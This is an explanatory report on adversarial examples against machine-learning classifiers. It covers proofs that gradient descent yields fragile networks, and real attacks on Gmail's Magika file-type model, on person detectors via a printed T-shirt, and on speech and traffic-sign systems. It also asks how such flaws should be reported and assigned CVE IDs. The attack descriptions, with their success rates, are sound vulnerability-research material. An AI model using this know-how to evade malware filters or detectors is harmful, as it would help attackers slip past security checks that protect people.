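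### Proofs that gradient descent can end in a fragile network

Showing that the training method is at fault requires a case where a robust network exists for the same data but training produces a fragile one. Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for certain two-layer networks that assign one of two labels, +1 or −1. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds or subtracts these outputs, and the sign of the total is the label.

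Usually, many different sets of parameters label every training example correctly. The tendency of a training method to arrive at some of these sets and not others is called its implicit bias. Vardi and colleagues rely on earlier proofs by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which treat gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. Once such training labels every example correctly, the parameters keep growing, but their proportions settle towards those of a solution to this problem:

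minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

N(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, and yᵢ is the correct label. Training thus tends towards small parameters that still put every example on the correct side with an output of at least 1. (Strictly, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, called the KKT conditions. Such a point need not be the best one.)

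In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve this also put the boundary as far as possible from the examples. In a network with two layers, small parameters can have the opposite effect. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with a data set that is easy to work through. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples. Example i has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples have the label +1 and the rest have −1. Here are two networks with one neuron per example, both of which label every example correctly:

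| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weight on its own position | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Each neuron's bias | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron's output for its own example | 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| L2 change that flips the label | at least 50 | 2.83 is enough |

In the robust network, the bias keeps all the other neurons switched off even after a small change to the input. In the fragile network, each of the other neurons sits exactly at 0, so any increase at its position in the input produces some output. To flip a +1 example, an attacker adds 0.04 at each of the 5,000 positions that belong to −1. The neuron for each position then outputs 0.0004, and together these outputs subtract 2 from the total, which falls from +1 to −1. The fragile network has smaller parameters, so it better solves the minimisation problem.

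The theorem covers inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other, where d is the number of values in each input. Some network can classify such data and be fooled only by changes proportional to √d, which is the best achievable robustness. But if both labels are common, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions can be fooled by a change of at most a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. When m grows in proportion to d, a change of fixed size is enough, however long the inputs are. The attacker can use the same change for all the training examples, adding it for one label and subtracting it for the other. This change depends only on the data, so it works on every network that such training might produce. That fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between models.

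The theorem's restrictions are severe. If the inputs are exactly at right angles to one another, there can be only about a third as many examples as dimensions, fewer than in the illustration above. For random inputs, the limit is roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. The theorem also covers only the training examples, not the new inputs that users care about.

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond those limits. They trained two-layer networks on up to about 32,000 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. A single change, much smaller than √d, flipped the classification of every example whose output was close to the minimum, which was at least 92% of the training set. In a separate test, varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

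Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the proof to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters in nearly perpendicular directions, and all the inputs in a cluster share a label. There is again a robust network, which can be fooled only by changes proportional to √d. Gradient flow instead leads to a network that labels new inputs correctly but can be fooled by changes proportional to √(d/k). With 100 clusters, √(d/k) is a tenth of √d. Because the training set can be enormous, a shortage of examples cannot explain this result, whatever its role in Schmidt and colleagues' problem.

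Frei and colleagues also compared the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both label new inputs correctly, but it takes a change on the scale of √d to make the nearest-neighbour classifier err, and a smaller one is enough for the network. This is good evidence that gradient descent causes the network's vulnerability, because storing the same examples gives a more robust classifier for the same task.

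Training in practice uses steps of finite size and stops after a finite time. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result under those conditions and described what goes wrong. For example, a classifier might have to tell animals from vehicles, where the animals form separate clusters of cats, dogs and horses. A robust network can have a neuron for each cluster. Under the conditions of the proof, gradient descent instead gives all the animal neurons nearly the same weights, an average of the three clusters, and does the same with the vehicle neurons. An attacker can then move a picture of an animal slightly away from all the animal clusters and towards all the vehicle clusters at once, and each part of that change pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

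Li and colleagues found that more detailed labels can prevent this. They trained a network to identify each input's cluster, then combined its answers into the two broad labels. Gradient descent provably learned the clusters separately, and the resulting classifier withstood changes proportional to √d. They also constructed a fragile network that fits the detailed labels well, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness. In this case, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the robust network.

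In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels resisted projected gradient descent better than networks trained with those labels merged into two. The improvement is only relative, since attackers easily fool ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten labels. The proof is also far from practical sizes, because it requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be 10 billion dimensions if the unstated constant were 1, compared with 3,072 in the synthetic experiment.

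Min and Vidal get a similar improvement by changing the neurons. They raise each neuron's output to a power and rescale it, which penalises inputs that point in a different direction from the neuron's weights. With K clusters whose centres have length 1, changes slightly larger than 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clusters, fool the averaging classifier. The classifier with separate clusters withstands changes up to about 0.71. Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers that they constructed by hand. Their claim that training produces such classifiers is partly a conjecture, which their experiments support.

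Gradient descent can also be too slow to reach a robust network even when it is heading towards one. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two neurons, a single input and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The safest boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each example. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but from almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only this one.

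### Changing the optimiser and changing the goal

Developers often train networks with variants of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each parameter, such as Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad. The choice of method affects which solution the network approaches during training. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that a slightly simplified form of Adam favours a margin based on the L∞ measure, whereas plain gradient descent favours one based on L2. As in the theorems above, this margin is defined in terms of the network's parameters, so it need not make the network harder to fool with L∞ changes to the input.

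Two comparisons favour stochastic gradient descent (SGD) over the adaptive methods, one of them more clearly than the other. Ma (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that networks trained by SGD were far more robust than those trained by adaptive methods, with little difference in ordinary accuracy. An earlier comparison, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), also concludes that SGD does better, either in its plain form or with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. One of these two forms produced the most robust network in three of four tests on CIFAR-10. The scores cover a range of budgets, and higher is better:

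| Optimiser | L∞, ordinary training | L∞, adversarial training | L2, ordinary training | L2, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| RMSProp | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Adagrad | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The advantage was less consistent after ordinary training. Plain SGD was the worst of the five optimisers against L∞ attacks, while SGD with momentum was the best against L∞ attacks and the worst against L2 attacks. Adversarial training improved every optimiser's scores by much more than switching optimisers did. The lowest L∞ score with adversarial training was more than three times the highest without it.

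Adversarial training still uses gradient descent. It changes the quantity that training tries to lower, from the average loss on the original examples to the average of the worst losses within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(f(θ, x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Mądry and colleagues minimised this with SGD by finding an adversarial example for each training picture and then taking an ordinary training step on it. They used Danskin's theorem to argue that such a step lowers the new objective. The theorem applies when the functions involved are smooth and the attack has found the worst case. Networks built from the neurons described above aren't perfectly smooth, and attacks rarely come with a guarantee of finding the worst case, but the loss fell consistently in the researchers' experiments. They trained the CIFAR-10 classifier described in the previous section this way.

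Classifiers trained by methods other than gradient descent are vulnerable too. Han and Rubinstein discuss decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines. A support vector machine compares a new input with stored training examples. Training sets how much each example counts by solving a constrained optimisation problem with a single best value. In one demonstration, changes too small for a person to notice made a support vector machine identify a photograph of one man, Adam, as another, Lucas.

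These demonstrations show that avoiding gradient descent alone doesn't protect a classifier. They don't show that all the models are equally fragile, because testing that would require attacks of equal strength within the same budget. They are also consistent with Frei and colleagues' result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which depends on tight clusters that lie far apart. In a collection of real photographs, pictures with different labels may be close together by L2 distance, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would be fragile there too.

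### What is left of the advisory's claim

Gradient descent sets a classifier's parameters during training and plays no part in labelling inputs afterwards. The advisory's statement that the vulnerability results from "using gradient descent to determine classification of inputs" is therefore wrong about how a classifier works. Its title, which refers to classifiers "trained via gradient descent", is more accurate. A phone app can contain a vulnerable classifier but no gradient descent code, so an engineer who searched the app for such code would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

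Even with that correction, the sentence is too strong as a claim about causes. The theorems support a narrower claim, that gradient descent is one of the causes for some data and some networks. Gradient descent isn't necessary for the flaw, because attackers have fooled models trained without it and untrained networks can have the flaw too. It also doesn't always make networks equally fragile, since it produces more robust ones with a different objective, more detailed labels or, in Min and Vidal's experiments, different neurons. CERT/CC acknowledges that other machine-learning systems can fail but limits its note to gradient descent, which is reasonable for an advisory but doesn't make the method the root cause.

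A different problem with the formal definition is that it calls ε "arbitrary". As the first section noted, this cannot mean every ε, however small. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the limit the robustness margin, which is the smallest change that alters a network's classification of any example in a given set.

For the 10,000-pixel classifier, whose score was 4, such a limit lies between five and six brightness steps. Changing each pixel by one step of 1/255 lowers the score by at most 0.02 × 10,000/255, or about 0.78. Five steps therefore leave the score at +0.08 or higher, and the label stays correct. Six steps can lower it to −0.71, which flips the label. Even the averaging classifier that Min and Vidal call non-robust reliably withstands changes slightly smaller than 1/√K.

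If the definition instead requires only that some ε exists, almost any classifier satisfies it. With a large enough ε, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a perfect classifier will correctly change its answer. The claim describes a flaw only if ε and the measure are fixed in advance and ε is too small for the attacker to change the correct label.

CERT/CC also states that an attacker who can interact with this type of algorithm can always fool it. No theorem discussed here proves this for neural networks in general. The proofs about training concern networks with two layers and two labels, so the only wrong label is the one the attacker wants. They don't show that an attacker can reach each of a thousand labels with a small change to the input. The evidence for that comes from attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, which reached every target label tested on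 one ImageNet classifier, usually with tiny changes.

When developers train a neural network by gradient descent to lower its average loss on unaltered examples, and do nothing further to make it robust, an attacker with full access can usually find a small change that makes the network give a correctly labelled picture a chosen wrong label. This is the strongest claim the evidence supports, and "usually" is based on tests of particular image classifiers. The size of the change has to be measured for each model. Developers who want to remove the cause have better reason to change the training objective, the labels or the design of the network than to replace gradient descent.

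## Showing that a deployed product is affected

When an altered input fools a model on a researcher's computer, the makers of products containing that model have reason to worry, but not yet enough information to act. Other parts of a product may block the input before it reaches the model or correct the mistake afterwards. To show that a product is affected, a finder has to name the product and version, state the security policy that the error violates, and specify what an attacker must be able to access and observe. The finder then has to reproduce the error in the complete product and measure how often it occurs.

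A test of Gmail's malware filter went through most of these steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Google uses it to send email attachments to the right specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the wrong scanner examines it and may find nothing. The researchers worked at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and had Gmail's permission for the test.

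### The product, the version and the policy

Vendors rarely reveal which model a product contains, and a version number often doesn't identify it. Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the same model. They checked by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the published model's. An outside finder can do the same with any product that shows its output. Agreement is stronger evidence on inputs where similar models tend to disagree, because two good classifiers agree on most ordinary inputs.

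Copies of a product with the same version number may also contain different models. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in the Georgetown University policy brief *Securing AI*, give the example of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face and adapts to that face over time. An image that fools one phone may have no effect on another with the same software. A finder should therefore test several devices or accounts, including a newly reset one, and record the date of each test.

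The security policy should state in one sentence what the product is supposed to prevent. Gmail's users expect it not to deliver a file that its own scanners would recognise as malicious, and misidentifying a file's type matters only because it can lead to such a delivery. The same error may violate the policy of one product and not another. If a camera system fails to detect a person, a shop counting its visitors gets a slightly wrong total, but a burglar alarm misses an intruder. Spring and colleagues similarly argue that a product's surroundings matter, since stickers on stop signs became a vulnerability of machine-learning systems only once there were self-driving cars to read the signs.

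### What the attacker can touch and see

Spring and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers and security staff mean different things by "threat model". Researchers declare theirs, for example by stating that the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255, while security staff base theirs on an investigation of what attackers can do or have done. Declared threat models let researchers compare attacks and defences on equal terms, but they give a vendor no reason to think that anyone can carry out the attack in practice.

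As the first section noted, a limit on how much each pixel can change is too strict for an attacker who can overwrite the whole picture file. An attacker standing in front of the camera can change their clothes as much as they like but can't touch most of the rest of the picture, so the limit is too strict for the clothes and too loose for the rest.

The size of the change matters even less for malware, because nobody looks at the bytes. As Nasr and colleagues explain, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its damage. They counted altered bytes mainly to compare the difficulty of attacks and the strength of defences. In practice, the file must still open and run, and limiting the number of changes does not ensure that.

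In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also studied data that a security company gave them from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector's output was uncertain for some 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

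This evidence has a gap because the 9,000 pages were all close to the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker had computed a page that the detector misclassified with high confidence, that page would have been far from the boundary and so not in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search.

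Attacks also take expertise and working time, which researchers seldom count. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A report that gives only the number of queries omits the expertise and time involved, which may affect whether anyone would attempt the attack.

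Lohn and Hoffman complain that researchers tend to assume the access an attack needs instead of demonstrating it. Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, shows why that access can be hard to get. The filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Its response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may never learn how a particular model labelled a test message.

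The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague to describe an attacker's access. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and another in which the attacker does not. A report should state whether the attacker needs the parameters, what the product returns (a score, a label or nothing), and how many attempts it allows. In the Gmail test, full access was realistic because anyone could download the parameters Gmail was using.

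### From the model to the complete product

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, with full access to the model. They took 100 recordings and randomly chose ten wrong transcripts for each. In all 1,000 attempts, DeepSpeech produced exactly the chosen transcript. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence and speech as silence.

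The altered recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone picked them up. The 100% success rate is therefore strong evidence that a service using this model to transcribe uploaded files is affected, but very little evidence that a smart speaker is. Carlini and Wagner expected later researchers to overcome this limit, but a finder who reports a flaw in a smart speaker has to show that the attack works on that speaker.

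Attacks with physical objects must also survive printing, lighting and movement. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2016 study behind the eyeglass frames in CERT/CC's advisory introduced a score for how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. An attacker can add this score to the quantity that the search minimises, so that the search favours printable colours.

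Unlike glasses, a T-shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks. Xu and colleagues filmed people in shirts printed with a checkerboard and tracked the squares to model how the cloth deforms. From 40 short videos, they computed a single pattern intended to hide the wearer in as many frames as possible, despite wrinkles and changes in brightness and colour. They targeted two publicly available programs that find people in pictures, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. The attack removes the person from the program's output, so it is related to targeted misclassification, with "no person" as the chosen answer.

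The researchers then printed the pattern on a shirt and recorded 24 new videos, in which the wearer walked with one or two people in ordinary clothes. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded:

| Test | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to video by computer | 74% | 61% |
| Printed shirt, indoors | 64% | 50% |
| Printed shirt, outdoors | 47% | 42% |
| Printed shirt, new places and people | 59% | 48% |
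| Printed shirt, all scenes | 57% | 47% |

An earlier pattern designed for flat cardboard had a success rate of only 18% against YOLOv2 when printed on a shirt. The new pattern worked well up to 4 metres from the camera and at angles up to 20 degrees. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. In the computer tests, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other in at most 13% of frames. Hu, Huang and colleagues later covered whole garments with a pattern so that the attack would work from more angles (*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, 2022).

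Whether escaping detection in 57% of frames is enough to defeat the alarm depends on the rest of the system. If a single detection sets off the alarm, the wearer has to escape detection in every frame. If frames were independent, the chance of doing so for ten in a row would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real chance is probably higher, but only a test with the complete alarm can measure it. Lohn and Hoffman describe the same problem for a camouflaged missile launcher, which a single frame from the wrong angle could reveal.

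Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system under real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to its model. A larger study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that existing attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but succeeded much less often overall than expected. This is probably because commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a stop sign at close range does not work if the car has already recognised it from a distance.

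In the road-sticker test that CERT/CC mentions, Keen Lab, a security research group at Tencent, observed the car's behaviour directly. If a car changes lanes in such a test, its vendor can't reply that a later component would have corrected the error, because the error has already reached the steering. To judge how reliable the attack is, however, the vendor also needs to know how many times it was tried and in which conditions it failed.

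The Gmail test gives stronger evidence about the model, Magika, than about Gmail as a whole. The researchers first attacked Magika without checking whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes fooled it for 90% of a test set of 1,130 files covering 113 types. When the files had to keep working, the researchers needed 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats. To test the complete product, they altered one malicious PDF, which also had to get past Gmail's other checks, and Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled. This delivery proves that the attack on Gmail was possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

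### Measuring how often it works

A file that makes libpng overflow its buffer will normally do so every time, so one crash is convincing evidence of the flaw. But a sticker meant to fool a car's image classifier may work on one drive and fail on the next. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) therefore argue that issues in machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software bugs, must meet thresholds of statistical validity.

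Suppose one finder reports 9 successes in 10 trials and another reports 90 in 100. Both observed a rate of 90%, but the second result says much more about the true rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses the difference. It comes from a method that, over many repeated experiments, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

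where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 in 10, this gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or 60% to 98%. For 90 in 100, it gives 0.885 ± 0.06, or 83% to 94%. The first finder can't rule out that the attack fails four times in ten.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred frames from one walk past a camera share the same person, lighting and route, so they are closer to one trial than to a hundred. In the T-shirt test, an interval based on the number of frames would be much too narrow, and the 24 videos are a better measure of the evidence. A finder who wants independent trials should repeat the whole attempt, including setting up the object.

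The success rate also needs a baseline, because classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker. Suppose a car misreads 30 of 100 altered signs and 25 of 100 ordinary ones. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +17, so the test doesn't show that the alteration has any effect. If the car instead misreads 90 of the altered signs, the difference is 65 points, with an interval of about 55 to 75, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

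When an attacker aims for a particular wrong label, the attack's success rate should be compared with the share of ordinary inputs that receive that label. Suppose only 1 of the 25 misread ordinary signs was read as the speed limit the attacker wanted, but all 30 of the misread altered signs were. Then even a 30% success rate would be good evidence. Xu and colleagues used a different control in their computer tests. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames in which the detector was failing on everybody.

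Choosing the best result after the fact can make an attack look more reliable than it is. If a finder makes 200 stickers that each work half the time and tests each one ten times, about two will succeed at least nine times by luck. If the finder reports one of those as 90% effective, the vendor will probably see it work about half the time. The finder can avoid this by picking the sticker with one set of trials and reporting its success rate from a new set.

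An attack with a low success rate can still be harmful. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time and the attacker can retry without penalty, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. The same rate is of little use to an attacker whose first failure triggers an alarm. The report should therefore include both the success rate and what happens after a failed attempt.

### What to send the vendor

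Lohn and Hoffman expect scanning for version numbers to work less well for machine-learning systems than for ordinary software, so they recommend that reports include a working demonstration, known as a proof of concept. They consider publishing one less risky than for ordinary software because attacks on models tend to be unreliable. The Gmail attack shows why the finder should check whether this generalisation holds for the product in question.

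The following items give a vendor enough to repeat the test, and each prevents a common failure:

| What to include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Product, version, settings, device or account, and test date | The vendor tests a different model or uses a different detection threshold. |
| The policy violated and the product's final behaviour | The vendor sees a wrong label but no consequence, and closes the report. |
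| The attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts | The vendor's engineers attack through an interface that real attackers cannot reach. |
| The exact altered file, its digital fingerprint and the unaltered original | Somebody forwards a compressed copy or a screenshot, and the small changes disappear. |
| For physical objects, the print size, materials, camera, distance, angle and lighting, with video | The vendor repeats the test from an angle at which the pattern doesn't work. |
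| All trials, including failures and unaltered controls, and how the finder chose the example | The vendor expects the best result and gets the average one. |

An attack can fail to reproduce on a different model, even one with nearly the same design and training data. In the tests on Magika, changing ten bytes fooled the attacked model about 90% of the time, but fooled a copy trained from a different random starting point only 35% of the time. Small changes to the file can also make an attack fail. Carlini and Wagner found that after a little random noise was added, their altered recordings no longer produced the chosen transcript. They could make recordings that still worked after MP3 compression, but the added sound had to be about 15 decibels louder.

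Testing the unaltered original helps the vendor tell these problems apart. If the vendor's system labels it differently from the finder's, the two setups differ, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the product is unaffected. If the labels match, the vendor should still repeat the attack enough times to detect one that works only occasionally, because an attack with a 20% success rate has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

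A vendor may also have changed the product since the finder's test. After Nasr and colleagues' experiments, Google replaced the model in Gmail with one that differs from the published version. If a file that fooled the old model fails against the new one, the product may still be vulnerable, because an attacker could compute another file.

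## Deciding whether the finding counts as a vulnerability

After a vendor repeats the finder's test and confirms that its product makes the mistake, somebody still has to decide whether the mistake is a vulnerability. The decision matters mainly because other people act on CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry must have a CVE ID. Commercial scanning tools also work largely from CVE IDs, so people running an affected system may never hear of a flaw that lacks one.

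The decision depends on whether the flaw violates a security policy, what level it sits at, whether someone can fix it independently of other flaws, and who owns the affected thing. It makes sense to ask these questions in this order because a flaw that violates no policy doesn't count as a vulnerability, and the level often answers the last two.

### Policy, level, fix and owner

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and apply to every organisation that assigns CVE IDs. They define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition adds CERT/CC's wording about violating an explicit or implicit security policy. A CNA should not count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, such as a shop camera miscounting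 visitors.

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four levels, from the settings of one installation up to the mathematics that many products share. They discuss trained models separately, and the table adds them as a fifth row.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One installation has an unsafe setting | A Linux computer on which any user can overwrite the system's programs |
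| Implementation | A product's code contains a fault | The libpng overflow |
| Protocol | The agreed rules for exchanging data are unsafe | A flaw in TLS, which encrypts web traffic (CVE-2014-3566) |
| Algorithm | The mathematical procedure is unsafe | MD5, the fingerprint algorithm (CVE-2004-2761) |
| Model object | One trained model's parameters produce the error | A published person detector |

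Flaws spread downwards through the first four levels. If a protocol is unsafe, every program that follows it correctly is unsafe unless its developers find a workaround. A model object is closest to an implementation, because someone publishes a particular version and other people install copies of it.

CNAs count flaws as separate vulnerabilities if developers can fix them independently. Separate buffer overflows in two web browsers get two CVE IDs, because fixing one does not fix the other. If both browsers contain the same faulty library, the library's flaw gets one ID.

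A finder who wants a CVE ID has to start with the CNA whose area of responsibility fits best, which is often the product's supplier. That CNA decides first whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, an organisation higher up in the CVE Program decides instead. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the program's dispute procedure.

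### The argument for giving the 2020 advisory a CVE ID

CERT/CC gave its advisory on gradient descent its own number, VU#425163, but no CVE ID. Spring and colleagues asked whether the rules then in force, version 3.0, called for one. Those rules took effect on 5 March 2020, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, two weeks before CERT/CC published the advisory.

Three of the rules concerned what counts as a vulnerability:

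- **Rule 7.1.1.** If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, the CNA had to accept that. Gradient descent has no owner to ask. Spring and colleagues say that the researchers who first described its use for neural networks come closest, but are a poor fit. They don't think this rules out an ID, since abandoned software can have vulnerabilities too.
- **Rule 7.1.2.** If the CNA found that an issue violated a product's security policy, it should count the issue as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could be such a policy. For example, a company may accept a malware filter that misses 1% of malicious files. An attacker who can turn any malicious file into one that the filter misses violates that policy.
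- **Rule 7.1.3.** A CNA could also count any new vulnerability report with a negative impact. Some products that use gradient descent will surely suffer a security impact, even if others do not.

Spring and colleagues think the last two rules, together with CNAs' discretion, make the strongest case. The argument from error rates applies better to a particular product than to gradient descent, because a training method has no error rate of its own.

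Rule 7.2.5 determined how many IDs to assign when a flaw came from a specification or from functionality that many products use. If there was a secure way to use it, each product that used it insecurely needed its own ID; otherwise, all the products shared one. Floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions, can be used securely because its rounding errors are well known and careful programmers can work around them. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that VU#425163 needed a single ID.

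The remaining rules posed few problems. The flaw was public and had no ID yet, anyone could use gradient descent, and the flaw fell within CERT/CC's area of responsibility as a coordinator. Under another rule, CNAs could consider nothing beyond the rules themselves. On this reading, the advisory qualified for a CVE ID.

The main precedent is MD5, which received a vulnerability ID because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. A program that computes MD5 perfectly still has this flaw, just as a classifier with faultless code can return the wrong label.

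The weakest step in the argument is the claim that there is no secure way to use gradient descent. A factory can safely use a classifier to sort its own parts under its own camera if no attacker can get near the parts. If such uses count as secure, or if the CNA was unsure, rule 7.2.5 called for a separate ID for each vulnerable product. MD5 also has safe uses, such as detecting accidental damage to a file, so the precedent partly answers this objection. But unlike MD5, gradient descent has no standards body and no replacement known to remove the flaw. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes MD5's specification, and developers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm.

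### Why analysts at CERT/CC called it a weakness

When Spring and colleagues discussed the question with CERT/CC's analysts, several people in the group preferred to treat the flaw as a category of vulnerability, like "buffer overflow". They were concerned that nobody owns the algorithm. They also pointed out that attackers can influence the inputs of some models much more than others, so a product trained by gradient descent isn't necessarily open to attack. Finally, they were concerned that many organisations require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE ID promptly, when the only known remedy for this one was defence in depth.

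The rules favoured assigning an ID, but some experienced analysts opposed it. Spring and colleagues leave open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list, had already published the category that the analysts wanted, CWE-1039, "Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations". It covers products that recognise things such as images or sounds but don't properly handle inputs that an attacker has altered. Spring and colleagues note that either a training method or a single model could be an example of it. The words "detection or handling" suggest that developers can address the weakness in the system around the model as well as in the model itself.

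In 2020, Spring and colleagues found only one CWE entry on attacks against machine learning, CWE-1039. They compared it with a list of 11 kinds of deliberate attack from a project led by Microsoft and Harvard, and concluded that at least ten more entries were needed. MITRE (2024) has since added one for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read.

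Developers can use a CWE number to learn what kind of mistake to avoid, but a hospital or bank can't use it to find out which of its products has the flaw. If a finder has shown that a named product is affected and the vendor files the report only as a weakness, the record won't identify that product to the people who use it.

### What an ID would change in practice

Spring and colleagues ran two thought experiments, one in which flaws in learning algorithms receive CVE IDs and one in which trained models receive them.

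Assigning an ID to an algorithm might have no effect. Vendors might refuse to say which products use the algorithm, claiming the choice is a trade secret, and a security team that did identify its affected systems would have no fix to install. Spring and colleagues think a more likely benefit is that owners would realise how many vulnerable systems they have, then reconsider whether they need them or how well they protect them.

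Assigning IDs to models would create more IDs than assigning them to algorithms, because one algorithm can produce many models. Spring and colleagues still expected no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs assigned in 2019. Each record could also give more specific advice. For a person detector that a printed shirt can fool, a record could recommend infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is much harder to produce than a printed one. An organisation could also require uniforms and have people enforce the rule. The main drawback is that researchers who think an ID reflects badly on their work might stop sharing their models.

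### What the current rules say

The CVE Program's rules now cite MD5, with its identifier, as an example of an accepted algorithm that became insecure as computers grew faster. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. They may not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign an ID so that people can refer to the issue. These rules support assigning an ID to VU#425163, although a security team would then have to respond to an ID with no fix.

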